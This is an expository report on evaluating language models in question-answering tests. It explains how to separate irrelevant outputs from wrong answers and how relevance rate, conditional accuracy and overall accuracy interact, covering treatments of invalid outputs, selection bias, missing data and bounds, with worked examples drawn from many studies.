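# Separating instruction-following failures from wrong answers in question-answering tests of language models

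## The three kinds of output and the three rates

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more of it. Researchers test how well a model answers questions by giving it a fixed set with known answers and counting how many it gets right. A wrong answer scores zero, as does an output that contains no answer, such as a list of further questions. A model that mostly answers wrongly can therefore have the same accuracy as one that mostly fails to answer, although their problems are different. Researchers can distinguish these problems by sorting the outputs before counting them.

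### How a question-answering test runs

The model receives a prompt containing a question and usually an instruction on how to reply, such as with a single letter, and writes an output. Either a parser (a program that finds the final answer by fixed rules) or a model judge (a second language model with grading instructions) then checks the output against the answer key and scores it, usually as one or zero.

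*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models in this way. It used 200 questions from each of three medical question sets and presented every question in five differently worded prompts. Replies were limited to ten tokens. On the multiple-choice sets, the parser took the first standalone letter from A to D. On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, it took the first of those words to appear. It recorded any output without a valid option as UNKNOWN.

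Some tests don't have the model write a reply. They compute a score only from the probability the model gives each permitted answer as the next token. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show how this can fail. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked the model to forecast whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of a hundred readers would answer it correctly. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token for the model Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion, but the scoring method rescaled that total to 100% and still returned a forecast. Because a test of this kind cannot register irrelevant outputs, the sorting described below applies only where the model writes its reply.

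Whether a model answers at all depends heavily on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question, as exam papers and quizzes often do. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to carry out requests, often in stages. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo-2 models, which come in a base version, a version with supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and a version trained further on which responses people prefer.

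In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, the kind of written task that crowdworkers do for pay. When the task was to write questions about the highlights of a news story, 24% of the outputs they examined continued the source text instead, for example by adding highlights. When the task was to write new captions based on an old one, 19% of the outputs they examined consisted of more instructions.

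None of this shows that a base model lacks the answer. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) offers one explanation for why a model might not give an answer it has. A base model may assign the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to a different instruction, but assign an even higher probability to text that isn't a response at all. In the paper's tests, an untuned model assigned the matching response the higher probability about as often as instruction-tuned models did. The form of the question also matters. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model given facts as sentences to complete beat its instruction-tuned version, queried through a chat interface, on every type of fact tested.

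### One question, three outputs

Take a question that *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) uses as an example: "Who was the first president of the United States?"

- "Who was the second president of the United States? Who was the third?" is an **irrelevant output**. So is a paragraph on how the Electoral College works. Its subject is close to the question, but it names nobody.
- "Abraham Lincoln" is a **question-relevant but incorrect answer**. It names a person, as the question requires, and names the wrong one.
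- "George Washington" is **correct**.

An output is relevant if it offers the kind of answer the question asks for. Its truth, length and fluency don't matter, though graders can get this wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a yes-or-no question with two replies, a correct "no" and a jumble of unrelated questions. The dataset's reference scores were 2 for the correct answer and 4 for the jumble.

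### The three rates

Once every output has a class, three fractions follow:

- The relevance rate, **R**, is the number of relevant answers, right or wrong, divided by the number of questions.
- Conditional accuracy, **C**, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of relevant answers.
- Overall accuracy, **A**, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

If a model gets 200 questions and produces 40 irrelevant outputs, 100 incorrect answers and 60 correct ones, then R is 160/200, or 80%; C is 60/160, or 37.5%; and A is 60/200, or 30%. Overall accuracy, A, is R times C. If a model gives no relevant answers, C is undefined because its denominator is zero.

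The three labels are descriptive rather than standard, and published studies make similar distinctions under other names, with slightly different boundaries. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) use "answer availability" for R as measured by a parser. Their parser found a final answer in 398 of 450 outputs (88%) from three Qwen models on a set of mathematics problems. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report exact-match accuracy alongside "instructional accuracy", which credits any answer of a valid type for the instruction, even a wrong one. For example, one instruction asks whether an animal can fly, yes or no. Answering "No" for an eagle would count towards instructional accuracy but not exact-match accuracy.

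Other definitions are looser. Efrat and Levy credit an output with "form consistency" if it would have been right for some input, so three sentences about a man out walking can pass even when the caption was about children playing a video game. The judge in *Reading the Room* (2026) labels a reply "problem-relevant" if it makes a meaningful attempt to answer the question or reason about it, so a page of working with no final answer can qualify.

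*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) separates cases where a model never starts to answer from cases where it starts and picks the wrong candidate, but it reports each as a share of errors rather than of all outputs. In the example above, irrelevant outputs make up 20% of all outputs but about 29% of errors, so comparisons between papers need to account for the different denominators.

### Borderline cases

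**A right answer in the wrong format.** If the instruction was to reply with a letter and the output is "George Washington", the answer is correct but the output is a format failure, and a strict parser will miss it. This very likely happened on a large scale in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), which counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the symbol of the right option. With options labelled A to D, two models of Microsoft's Phi-3 family scored 0.03% and 0.00%. Guessing would have scored far higher, so ignorance is a poor explanation for these results. Strict matching makes following the format part of what the test measures, which is reasonable if other software must read the letter, but not if the aim is to find out what the model knows.

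Yang and Hou split outputs cut off at the length limit by whether a final answer had already appeared. Under a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen outputs on mathematics were cut off before giving an answer, and one was cut off after. An output that contains an answer can go into the usual classes, but one without an answer is irrelevant by the definition, even if all of its working was to the point. (The word "irrelevant" fits badly here, and the judge in *Reading the Room* might well pass the same text.) Counting such outputs in R assumes that the limit is a fair part of the test. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, instead leaves 133 truncated replies and 65 failed calls out of the denominator. That assumes the missing replies would have resembled the others, which is doubtful if harder problems produce longer working.

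Some outputs give an option that is not on the list. Suppose a question about the first president lists Washington, Adams, Jefferson and Lincoln as options A to D. The output "E" picks out nobody, and Yang and Hou's parser rejects such letters by checking them against the number of options. "Benjamin Franklin" is harder to classify. It is a wrong answer to "Who was the first president?" but not an answer to "Which of these four was the first president?" *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026), which has language models fill in surveys as simulated people, counted 67 out-of-range responses among 197,000, separately from 207 omissions. An off-list reply can also be an answer to a different question. In one of the paper's surveys, roughly 50 of 300 simulated respondents answered a two-option question with a number meant for a later question.

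Treating every off-list reply as a failure also assumes that the list includes a valid option. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with no valid option. Models with alignment training often chose an invalid option anyway, when rejecting the list would have been better.

**Several answers at once.** When an output gives more than one answer, the score depends on the parser's rule. If an output gives A as its final answer and then gives B, Hariprasad's rule of taking the first letter yields A, while Yang and Hou's parser, which takes the last final-answer line, yields B. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) would reject the reply, because its rules treat duplicate answers as invalid even when a reader can make out the intention. Taking the first answer assumes that what follows is noise, taking the last assumes that the model corrected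 itself, and rejecting both treats an undecided reply as no answer. Base models can produce such noise. GPT-2 seldom stopped on its own, so Efrat and Levy accepted any output that began with a valid answer, whatever came after.

**A refusal and "I don't know"** are both abstentions, meaning that the model declines to answer. Neither offers an answer of the requested kind, so a three-way sort counts both as irrelevant. *Making the Most of your Model* similarly labels "I don't know" incomplete and "Abraham Lincoln" complete. The drawback is that this puts an honest admission in the same class as gibberish. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) has an "uninformative" class that includes endless repetition, empty outputs and "I am not sure", though it keeps them as subtypes. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), where the model must answer from a supplied text, the label NOT_ATTEMPTED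 covers both replies that fail to engage with the question and replies stating that the text does not contain the answer. Merging such replies treats them as equally bad for the user. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives zero to two kinds of non-answer but reports them separately. It uses "no conclusion" when a model recognised that it lacked necessary information, such as an image it could not interpret, and "no response" when an error or a content filter left nothing to score. This report later covers tests that score abstentions separately.

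A reply that gives an answer but expresses doubt is still an answer, not an abstention. A grading prompt reproduced in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a reply that names both of Barack Obama's daughters and adds that the writer is unsure. Because models sometimes answer and then hedge, *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) checks each reply for a yes or no before checking for the wording of a refusal. The order affected only 38 of the study's 23,544 replies.

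### A class of output is not a cause

The label "irrelevant" describes the text of an output. An instruction-following failure is one possible cause of irrelevant output, along with truncation, refusal and parser error.

A model can fail to follow an instruction without getting the answer wrong, and vice versa. In *Wrong and More Confident*, 58.3% of replies to prompts that requested only an answer also included an explanation. Those replies disobeyed the instruction, but many may have contained a correct answer. One output can also fail in both ways. *KCIF* (2024), a benchmark that has models alter the text of their answer, gives the example of a model that picks the wrong option and also misapplies the alternating capitals it was told to use. *KCIF* counts that output as both an instruction error and a knowledge error.

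Hariprasad counts every UNKNOWN as an instruction-following failure. This may often be right. Meditron-7B, a model with extra medical training but no instruction tuning, had an UNKNOWN rate of 99% on PubMedQA, while the four instruction-tuned models had rates between 0% and 7.2% under the same ten-token limit. But a model that opened by restating the patient's symptoms would use up its ten tokens before reaching its answer, and the parser would also record UNKNOWN.

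Telling the causes apart requires changing the suspected cause and running the question again. Yang and Hou tested the length limit. Five of 300 outputs from two DeepSeek models hit the 2,048-token limit with no final answer. When the limit was raised to 8,192 tokens, all five reached one, and three were correct under the parser's scoring. Guo and colleagues deleted the line in the prompt that told readers of the quoted question to answer A, B, C or D. The stray letters disappeared on all three Qwen3 models in the experiment, so those models had been following that line instead of the instruction being scored.

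## How one accuracy figure mixes two rates

The relation A = R × C follows directly from the definitions of the three rates. If N is the number of questions, V the number of relevant answers and K the number of correct ones, then

A = K/N = (V/N) × (K/V) = R × C

because V cancels out. For K/V to be a true proportion, every correct answer must also count as relevant. That can fail when one procedure decides relevance and another decides correctness. If a parser finds 100 answers and a model judge, reading the full text, marks 110 outputs correct, C comes out at 110%.

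Overall accuracy is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are right, so many pairs of rates give the same figure. An overall accuracy of 48% fits a model that answers every question and gets 48% right, one that answers 60% and gets 80% of those right, and one that answers 48% and gets all of those right. Neither rate can be lower than the overall accuracy, since neither can exceed 100%. If overall accuracy is 97%, both rates are at least 97%, and separating them adds little. If it is 20%, either rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

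### Two models whose ranking reverses

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 480 | 585 |
| Question-relevant but incorrect answers | 120 | 365 |
| Irrelevant outputs | 400 | 50 |
| Relevance rate, R | 60% | 95% |
| Conditional accuracy, C | 80% | 61.6% |
| Overall accuracy, A | 48% | 58.5% |

Model 2 leads by 10.5 points on overall accuracy, and Model 1 leads by 18.4 points on conditional accuracy. Someone who sees only A would conclude that Model 2 knows more. Someone who sees only C would conclude the opposite, and might not notice that Model 1 left 400 questions without an answer. (Model 1 may also have answered mostly easy questions, which a later section takes up by splitting this example by difficulty.)

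### Splitting the gap between two models

How much of the 10.5-point gap comes from relevance and how much from correctness? A convenient method multiplies the difference in each rate by the average of the other rate, taking Model 2 minus Model 1 throughout:

- The relevance part is 35 points × 70.8%, or about +24.8 points.
- The correctness part is −18.4 points × 77.5%, or about −14.3 points.

By this calculation, Model 2 gains 24.8 points by answering more often and loses 14.3 points by answering less accurately, for a net gain of 10.5 points.

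The split is a convention, because the effect of a change in one rate on A depends on the level of the other. If Model 1's R rises to 95% while C stays at 80%, A rises by 28.0 points, to 76%. Lowering C to 61.6% then reduces A by 17.5 points. In the reverse order, lowering C first reduces A by only 11.1 points, because the model is answering only 60% of the questions, and raising R then adds 21.6. Both orders give a final A of 58.5%, and the counts provide no reason to prefer either. Using averages gives each rate's contribution as the midpoint of its two values. An analyst could also keep the 28.0 and the −11.1 and report the remaining −6.4 points as a joint effect of the two changes.

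The split also can't be used to predict how Model 1 would do if it answered more often, because its accuracy on the extra questions could be higher or lower than on the ones it already answers.

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy even if they differ by several points both in how often they give a valid answer and in how often their valid answers are correct. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, tested six AI systems on 2,492 four-option questions about Bazi, a Chinese tradition of interpreting birth charts. GLM-5.3 scored 75.08%, and Qwen3.8-Max scored about a quarter of a point lower, at 74.84%. But GLM-5.3 failed to give a valid answer on only 0.24% of questions, against 5.98% for Qwen3.8-Max. If the difference in each rate is weighted by the two models' average on the other rate, Qwen3.8-Max's lower rate of valid answers reduces its score by about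 4.4 points relative to GLM-5.3, and its higher accuracy on valid answers adds about 4.2.

### What an irrelevant output earns

So far each irrelevant output has earned nothing. Researchers also use other treatments, and most of them fit one formula:

score = A + q × (1 − R)

Here q is the credit for each irrelevant output. Applied to the example, the usual treatments give these scores:

| Treatment | Credit, q | Model 1 | Model 2 |
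|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0 | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Give chance credit | 0.25 | 58.0% | 59.75% |
| Replace with a random guess | 0 or 1, averaging 0.25 | 58.0% on average | 59.75% on average |
| Exclude | the model's own C | 80.0% | 61.6% |

The last row, which excludes irrelevant outputs, fits the same formula with q equal to C, since RC + C(1 − R) = C. Excluding these outputs therefore gives the same score as assuming that the model would have done equally well on the questions it failed to answer. For Model 1, this credits it with 320 correct answers that it did not give.

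With a fixed credit, Model 2 leads when q is below 0.30, and Model 1 leads when it is above. Chance credit on four-option questions is 0.25, just below the threshold. With three options and the same counts, the credit would be a third, and Model 1 would lead by 61.3% to 60.2%. With ten options, Model 2 would lead by 59.0% to 52.0%. The ranking can therefore depend on the number of wrong options per question, even if every output stays in the same class.

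The top three systems in Li and Huang's evaluation also change order with each treatment of invalid answers. Counting invalid answers as wrong, which is their main rule, puts Kimi-K3 first (75.56%), then GLM-5.3, then Qwen3.8-Max. Excluding them puts Qwen3.8-Max first (79.60%), then Kimi-K3 (79.52%), then GLM-5.3 (75.26%). Li and Huang did not try chance credit, but their published rates imply 76.8% for Kimi-K3, 76.3% for Qwen3.8-Max and 75.1% for GLM-5.3. None of these rankings is strong evidence that one system is better than another, because their tests detected no difference among the three on the original list of 3,000 questions, from which they drew the 2,492.

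#### Counting as wrong

Marking every invalid output as incorrect is the simplest rule, and it needs no assumption about what the model might have answered. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024), which examines whether models can pick the right option without seeing the question, uses this rule. *Beyond Accuracy* applies it to both of its kinds of non-answer because neither is a correct answer, whatever the reason for it. The weakness of the rule is that the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish invalid outputs from wrong answers. Reporting the relevance rate separately removes this ambiguity.

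#### Chance credit

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed models the four answer options without the question. They gave invalid outputs, such as "(E)", a score of 0.25, the same as a random guess. They thought a zero would be unfair because the strange prompt had probably caused the mistake.

This suits their purpose because they wanted to know whether models beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer, and a model confused by the prompt should land near that baseline instead of far below it. The choice also mattered little. In 100 of their 108 combinations of prompt, model and dataset, more than 95% of outputs were valid, so the credit could add at most 1.25 points. Their claims also held when they repeated the experiments with invalid outputs marked wrong.

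Chance credit is harder to defend in a test of what a model can do for a user. A model that produced only gibberish would score 25%, and Model 1 would get credit for 100 correct answers from 400 outputs that contain no answer.

#### A random guess

Some tests replace a missing answer with a random guess. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a test of about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. Its scoring program searches an output for an answer with one pattern and then with another. If both fail, the program picks an option at random. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes a random fallback as standard in multiple-choice testing.

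Random guesses earn the same as chance credit on average, but they add noise. In the example, guessing alone gives Model 1's score a standard deviation of about 0.9 points and Model 2's about 0.3. The expected gap is only 1.75 points, so guessing alone would put Model 1 ahead in roughly one scoring run in forty, even with the same responses from both models. Fractional credit avoids this noise. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses it for a related problem, giving the correct option an equal share of the credit when it ties with others for the best score.

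A random guess also hides the relevance rate, R. Once the program fills in an option, it looks like any other answer, so R appears to be 100% unless the researchers kept a separate count. A model that never gave a readable answer on MMLU-Pro would still score about 11%.

The fallback can even differ within one test. When an output contains no valid answer, *MMMU* (2023) picks a random option if the question is multiple-choice but marks the answer wrong if the question is open. A failure on a multiple-choice question can therefore still be scored as correct, so a model's total depends partly on which type of question its failures occur on.

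Nowak and colleagues avoid random picks in their own method. The model writes out the text of its chosen option, and a second program selects the listed option closest to it in meaning. If they can't extract an answer, they use the last sentence of the output. They report that this seldom happens, but it means that even an unrelated output would be matched to one of the options.

#### Excluding

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked models to rate the responsibility or blame a person in a story deserves as high, medium, low or none. They computed accuracy only over outputs from which their parser could extract one of those labels. They noted that high agreement with human judgments doesn't establish that a model reliably produces an answer that can be scored, so they also reported the rate of valid outputs.

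Excluding invalid answers can also remove valid ones. Yu and colleagues also compare how models and people rank the characters within a story, and for that measure they drop any story with an invalid answer. If 5% of answers were invalid and spread at random across stories with three characters each, this rule would remove about 14% of the stories.

Excluding an output makes most sense when it is neither a success nor a failure at the thing under study. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measures how often a misleading cue draws a model to a wrong option. A refusal shows neither that the model followed the cue nor that it kept to the right answer. The paper leaves refusals and malformed replies out of the denominator, so they count as neither, and reports them separately.

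*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell universal norms from those of a particular culture, instead keeps unreadable responses in the denominator but doesn't count them as errors of any type. This lowers every error rate. In the example, Model 1 would have an error rate of 12% and Model 2 one of 36.5%, while a model that never answered would have an error rate of 0%. Subtracting such a rate from 100% counts every unreadable response as correct.

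#### Two treatments in one study

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models mathematics questions twice, once with the correct option and once without it. In the second condition the right response was ABSTAIN, which the prompt listed as a permitted reply, so it counts here as a relevant answer. Kim and Jung exclude incomplete responses from both conditions. They count a completed response without a readable label as wrong in the first condition but exclude it from the second.

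They made the change because, with the correct option gone, they wanted to know whether a model abstains or picks a bad option, and an unreadable response does neither. But the choice greatly affects some models' scores. With the correct option present, GPT-4.1-nano scored 78.1%, and about 12% of its responses had no readable label. Excluding those would have raised its score to about 89%.

In the other condition, Qwen3-8B abstained in 89.0% of its usable responses and GPT-5-mini in 85.6%. But only 76.9% of Qwen3-8B's responses were usable, compared with nearly all of GPT-5-mini's, so Qwen3-8B abstained in about 68% of all its responses and GPT-5-mini in about 85%. Kim and Jung warn readers to take Qwen3-8B's low usable rate into account.

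The mixed rules also complicate one of the paper's main comparisons, between accuracy with the correct option present and the abstention rate without it. Qwen3-8B has the smallest gap, 2.4 points, but it also lost nearly a quarter of its responses in the second condition, so part of its apparent consistency comes from the change of denominator.

### The precision of conditional accuracy

Conditional accuracy rests on fewer outputs than overall accuracy, so for a rate of the same size it is less certain. Its standard error, which estimates how much the figure would vary from one sample of similar questions to another, is

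√(C × (1 − C) / V)

The standard error for Model 1 is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600), or about 1.6 points. For Model 2 it is √(0.616 × 0.384 / 950), also about 1.6 points. Model 1 has fewer relevant answers, which raises its standard error, but its 80% rate is further from 50%, which lowers it by a similar amount. If Model 1 had reached 80% on all 1,000 questions, its standard error would have been about 1.3 points.

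The conditional accuracies are 80% and 61.6%, each with a 95% margin of about 3 points (roughly twice the standard error), so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 18.4-point gap. However, the two models may have answered different kinds of questions. The margins don't account for that possibility, and a larger sample would not remove the problem.

Because both models are given the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise than two separate margins of error. Li and Huang use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Such a test can draw on every question when comparing overall accuracy, but only on those that both models answered relevantly when comparing conditional accuracy.

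When R is low, the loss of precision becomes serious. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked models to predict how real people had answered survey questions. In one version of the task, the model had to give a probability for every possible answer, and the researchers took the most probable one as its prediction. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, 85% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B were invalid, leaving 440 valid outputs out of about 2,900, and the researchers call these results unusable. If the outputs are independent, the model's conditional accuracy of 18% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with about 0.7 if all of them had been valid.

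In Hariprasad's tests, Meditron-7B had a 99% UNKNOWN rate on PubMedQA, which left only about ten answers in 1,000 outputs. A conditional accuracy of 50% on ten answers would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

The formula is unreliable when there are very few answers. If a model gives three relevant answers and all are correct, C is 100% and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. The Wilson interval, which Li and Huang use for their overall scores, works better in such cases. For three correct answers out of three, it runs from about 44% to 100%.

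If a model gives no relevant answers, C is undefined and can't be worked out from A, which is zero in every such case. Entering C as 0% would be a mistake, because that describes a model that gave relevant answers and got them all wrong. Anyone who averages C over several subjects has to leave out any subject without relevant answers and say so. Overall accuracy is always defined, because the number of questions is never zero.

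### Which question each figure answers

Overall accuracy, with irrelevant outputs counted as wrong, measures how often someone who runs this model with this prompt and this parser will get a correct answer. Chen and colleagues reserve this measure for cases where a simulated respondent must return a usable answer. Their main results exclude invalid outputs, but they report the stricter figures as well. When invalid outputs count as wrong, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the World Values Survey falls from 18% to 3%. On questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, 57% of its outputs were invalid and its accuracy falls from 51% to 22%. Their conclusion holds under both measures. They compared the models with a simple lookup of what people of similar background usually answer. The lookup always returns an answer, so counting invalid outputs as wrong can only widen its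 lead over the models.

Conditional accuracy estimates how well a model would do if its outputs were repaired, for example with a clearer prompt or a second attempt. The estimate is correct only if the model would do as well on the questions with missing answers as on the others. Without that assumption, the counts give only a range. Model 1's accuracy would stay at 48% if all 400 of its missing answers turned out wrong after the repair, and would reach 88% if they were all right. Model 2 has only 50 missing answers, so its accuracy would be between 58.5% and 63.5%.

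These ranges can still help someone choose between the models. To beat Model 2's best case, a repaired Model 1 would need more than 155 of its 400 missing answers to be correct, or about 39%. That is well above guessing but about half its accuracy on the questions it did answer. Someone who needs the best model and can change the prompt therefore has good reason to try the repair. If the models must be used as they are, Model 2 is the better choice.

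Trying the repair gives better evidence than assuming its result. *ScopeBench* first reread the unreadable responses with more permissive patterns, which required no new output. For three models with many such responses, it then sent the original prompt once more. Rereading recovers answers that were already there, whereas resending the prompt gives the model another chance, so the resulting score describes a system that retries. That score is too high for an application that won't retry.

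Neither A nor C reflects how much harm each kind of failure does. Model 2 gives 365 wrong answers and Model 1 gives 120. A user can often see that an irrelevant output has failed and ask again, but may act on a wrong answer without noticing. Where wrong answers do serious harm, Model 1 could be the better choice even unrepaired and with lower overall accuracy. Measures such as the F-score and c@1, which a later section explains, treat unanswered questions differently from wrong answers.

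## When conditional accuracy misleads

Conditional accuracy counts only the questions a model answers, so two models that take the same test may be scored on different questions. If a model answers the easy questions and produces irrelevant outputs on the hard ones, its conditional accuracy will be high for that reason alone. This selection effect is the main objection to comparing models by C.

### The example, split by difficulty

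Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example are easy and 500 are hard. Both models answer every easy question, but Model 1 answers only 100 of the hard ones and Model 2 answers 450.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered | 500 | 500 |
| Correct on easy questions | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Hard questions answered | 100 | 450 |
| Correct on hard questions | 30 (30%) | 135 (30%) |
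| Conditional accuracy, C | 480/600 = 80% | 585/950 = 61.6% |

The models are equally accurate on each kind of question, so the whole 18.4-point gap in C comes from the mix of easy and hard questions among their relevant answers. Easy questions make up 83% of Model 1's relevant answers and 53% of Model 2's. If both models gave relevant answers to every question, with the same accuracy on each kind, each would get 450 easy and 150 hard questions right and score 60%.

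Overall accuracy doesn't show the tie either. Model 2's 10.5-point lead on A comes from the 350 extra hard questions it answers, 105 of them correctly. In the previous section, the two models scored the same when each irrelevant output earned a credit of 0.30. This credit equals their accuracy on hard questions, and all the irrelevant outputs were on hard questions.

A model can be more accurate than another on both easy and hard questions and still have lower conditional accuracy. If Model 2 got 94% of the easy questions and 36% of its hard ones right, its conditional accuracy would be 66.5%, still 13.5 points below Model 1's.

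Ranking models by C also rewards skipping questions. If Model 1 skipped every hard question, its conditional accuracy would rise from 80% to 90% while its overall accuracy fell from 48% to 45%. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every non-answer as wrong, partly to remove this incentive.

The problem also affects comparisons of one model under two prompts. Suppose a clearer prompt turned Model 1's results into Model 2's. C would fall by 18.4 points, and the new prompt would seem to have made the model less accurate, when it had only led the model to attempt more hard questions. C can also understate a model's accuracy on the whole test, as it would if a safety filter blocked easy questions because they mentioned poisons.

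Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, produced a pure selection effect with real data. They took two image classifiers that made identical predictions and differed only in when they withheld them. One withheld any prediction whose top probability was below 0.8, and the other used a threshold of 0.5. The stricter classifier covered 20 percentage points fewer images, and its average score on those it did classify was 0.06 higher. (The score was the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities and has a maximum of 1.)

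An analyst can often detect such selection by checking another model's accuracy on the unanswered questions. Suppose Model 2's irrelevant outputs fall evenly across the hard questions. Then about 81% of its answers are correct on questions Model 1 also answered, but only 30% are correct on questions Model 1 did not answer, so the latter were clearly harder.

### Three kinds of missing answer

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Treating each irrelevant output as a missing answer gives three cases:

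- **Missing completely at random:** an irrelevant output is equally likely on every question, whether or not the model would have answered correctly. A network fault that wiped one output in ten would have this effect. C then estimates accuracy on the whole test without bias.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of an irrelevant output depends on recorded features of the question, such as its subject or difficulty. Among questions with the same features, it has no link to whether the model would have been right. The example fits this case if the 100 hard questions that Model 1 answered are typical hard questions. C is misleading here, but an analyst can correct it using the recorded features.
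- **Missing not at random:** even among questions with the same recorded features, irrelevant outputs are more likely where the model would have been wrong (or where it would have been right). A model that answers hard questions only when it knows the answer is one example. Its accuracy on the hard questions it answered then overstates how it would do on the rest.

The scores alone can't distinguish the last two cases, because the evidence that would do so consists of answers that don't exist.

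Choe and colleagues call the completely random case unrealistic, but they argue that a classifier's answers are missing at random whenever the test data are independent of its training data. The classifier receives only the input, so for any given input, whether it abstains can't depend on the correct label.

This argument only partly applies to language models. It holds the entire input fixed, whereas an analyst usually has only rough features such as a difficulty rating. It also concerns a classifier that makes a prediction before deciding whether to reveal it. A language model produces its working and its answer as one text, so a run that goes wrong may also be longer and hit the length limit. Answers would then tend to be missing from the runs that would have given wrong ones, even across repeated runs of a single question.

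A model that doesn't answer a question may also have no unstated answer to recover. If it responds to a question about the first president with a paragraph on the Electoral College, there is no unstated name behind the paragraph. How accurate the model would have been if it had answered depends on what would have made it answer.

Missing answers tend to cluster. Yang and Hou found outputs cut off before an answer only on mathematics problems, and none among their 750 outputs on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A conditional accuracy pooled over the two sets would therefore give mathematics too little weight.

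Refusals can be just as uneven. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used 25 models as judges on four tasks. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time when asked which of two passages better answered a query, but never on the other three tasks.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious remedy makes no assumption about why answers are missing. It uses the ranges from the previous section, which run from A, if every missing answer is wrong, to A + (1 − R), if every one is right. The range is 48% to 88% for Model 1 and 58.5% to 63.5% for Model 2. Both ranges contain the true figure of 60%, but they overlap, so we can't use them to rank the models. Model 1 could be anywhere from 15.5 points behind to 29.5 points ahead.

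The width of each range is 1 − R, the share of missing answers. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) derive the general version for ratings on a scale and show that, without further assumptions, no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true value.

Modest assumptions can narrow the range between these limits. If the missing answers would have been no more accurate than the relevant ones, the upper limits fall to the two values of C, 80% and 61.6%. If the missing answers would have been at least as accurate as random guessing among four options, the lower limits rise to 58% and 59.75%. The first assumption can fail, for example, when the model refuses easy questions, and the second when tempting wrong options push accuracy below chance.

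Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong narrow their ranges with a proxy, a measurement available even for cases with a missing outcome. To estimate average customer satisfaction, they had language models score transcripts of customer-service conversations, some of which had no customer rating. This made the ranges about 89% narrower in experiments that combined real dialogues with simulated data. The method requires the proxy to be unrelated to whether the outcome is missing, among cases with the same true outcome and recorded features.

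In a question-answering test, a second model's result on each question might serve as the proxy. But that result also depends on the question's difficulty, which affects whether the first model answers, so the analyst would also have to adjust for difficulty.

When few answers are missing, the bounds are very close together. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a visual recognition test with 500 images, gives GPT a range of 51.4% to 51.6% on its main task because one response was missing. These bounds cover only technical failures. Invalid outputs count as wrong at both ends, so the narrow range doesn't show how the model would have scored if they had been repaired. The bounds also don't account for sampling error.

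#### Bounds on the effect of an experiment

Researchers can also bound the difference between two experimental conditions. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested whether cues about a renter's identity changed AI systems' housing recommendations. The study's parser could not read 209 of 6,840 outputs, and the failure rate varied with the cue. For the model gpt-5.6-luna, the rate was 4.74% with no cue and 2.37% with one of two names.

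The researchers therefore replaced the missing outputs with extreme values instead of dropping them. Every range for the effect of identity still included zero. That doesn't prove that identity had no effect, but the ranges limit how large an effect could have been missed because of the missing outputs. For the gap in rent, the bounds were about $140 either side of zero, compared with a $700 effect documented elsewhere in the paper.

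*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, uses a milder check. Its main analysis excludes refusals and unreadable outputs, and an alternative analysis replaces each with the most common answer to that item. The alternative assumes that the missing replies would have matched the majority, so it can't show how the results would change if models refused instead of giving minority answers.

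#### The AMEL imputation test

Extreme assumptions moved the result much further in *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of whether a model's verdict on an item changes after a run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation. Twelve models gave yes-or-no judgements on computer code, forum comments and meals. They judged each item alone and after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, with answers that were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split.

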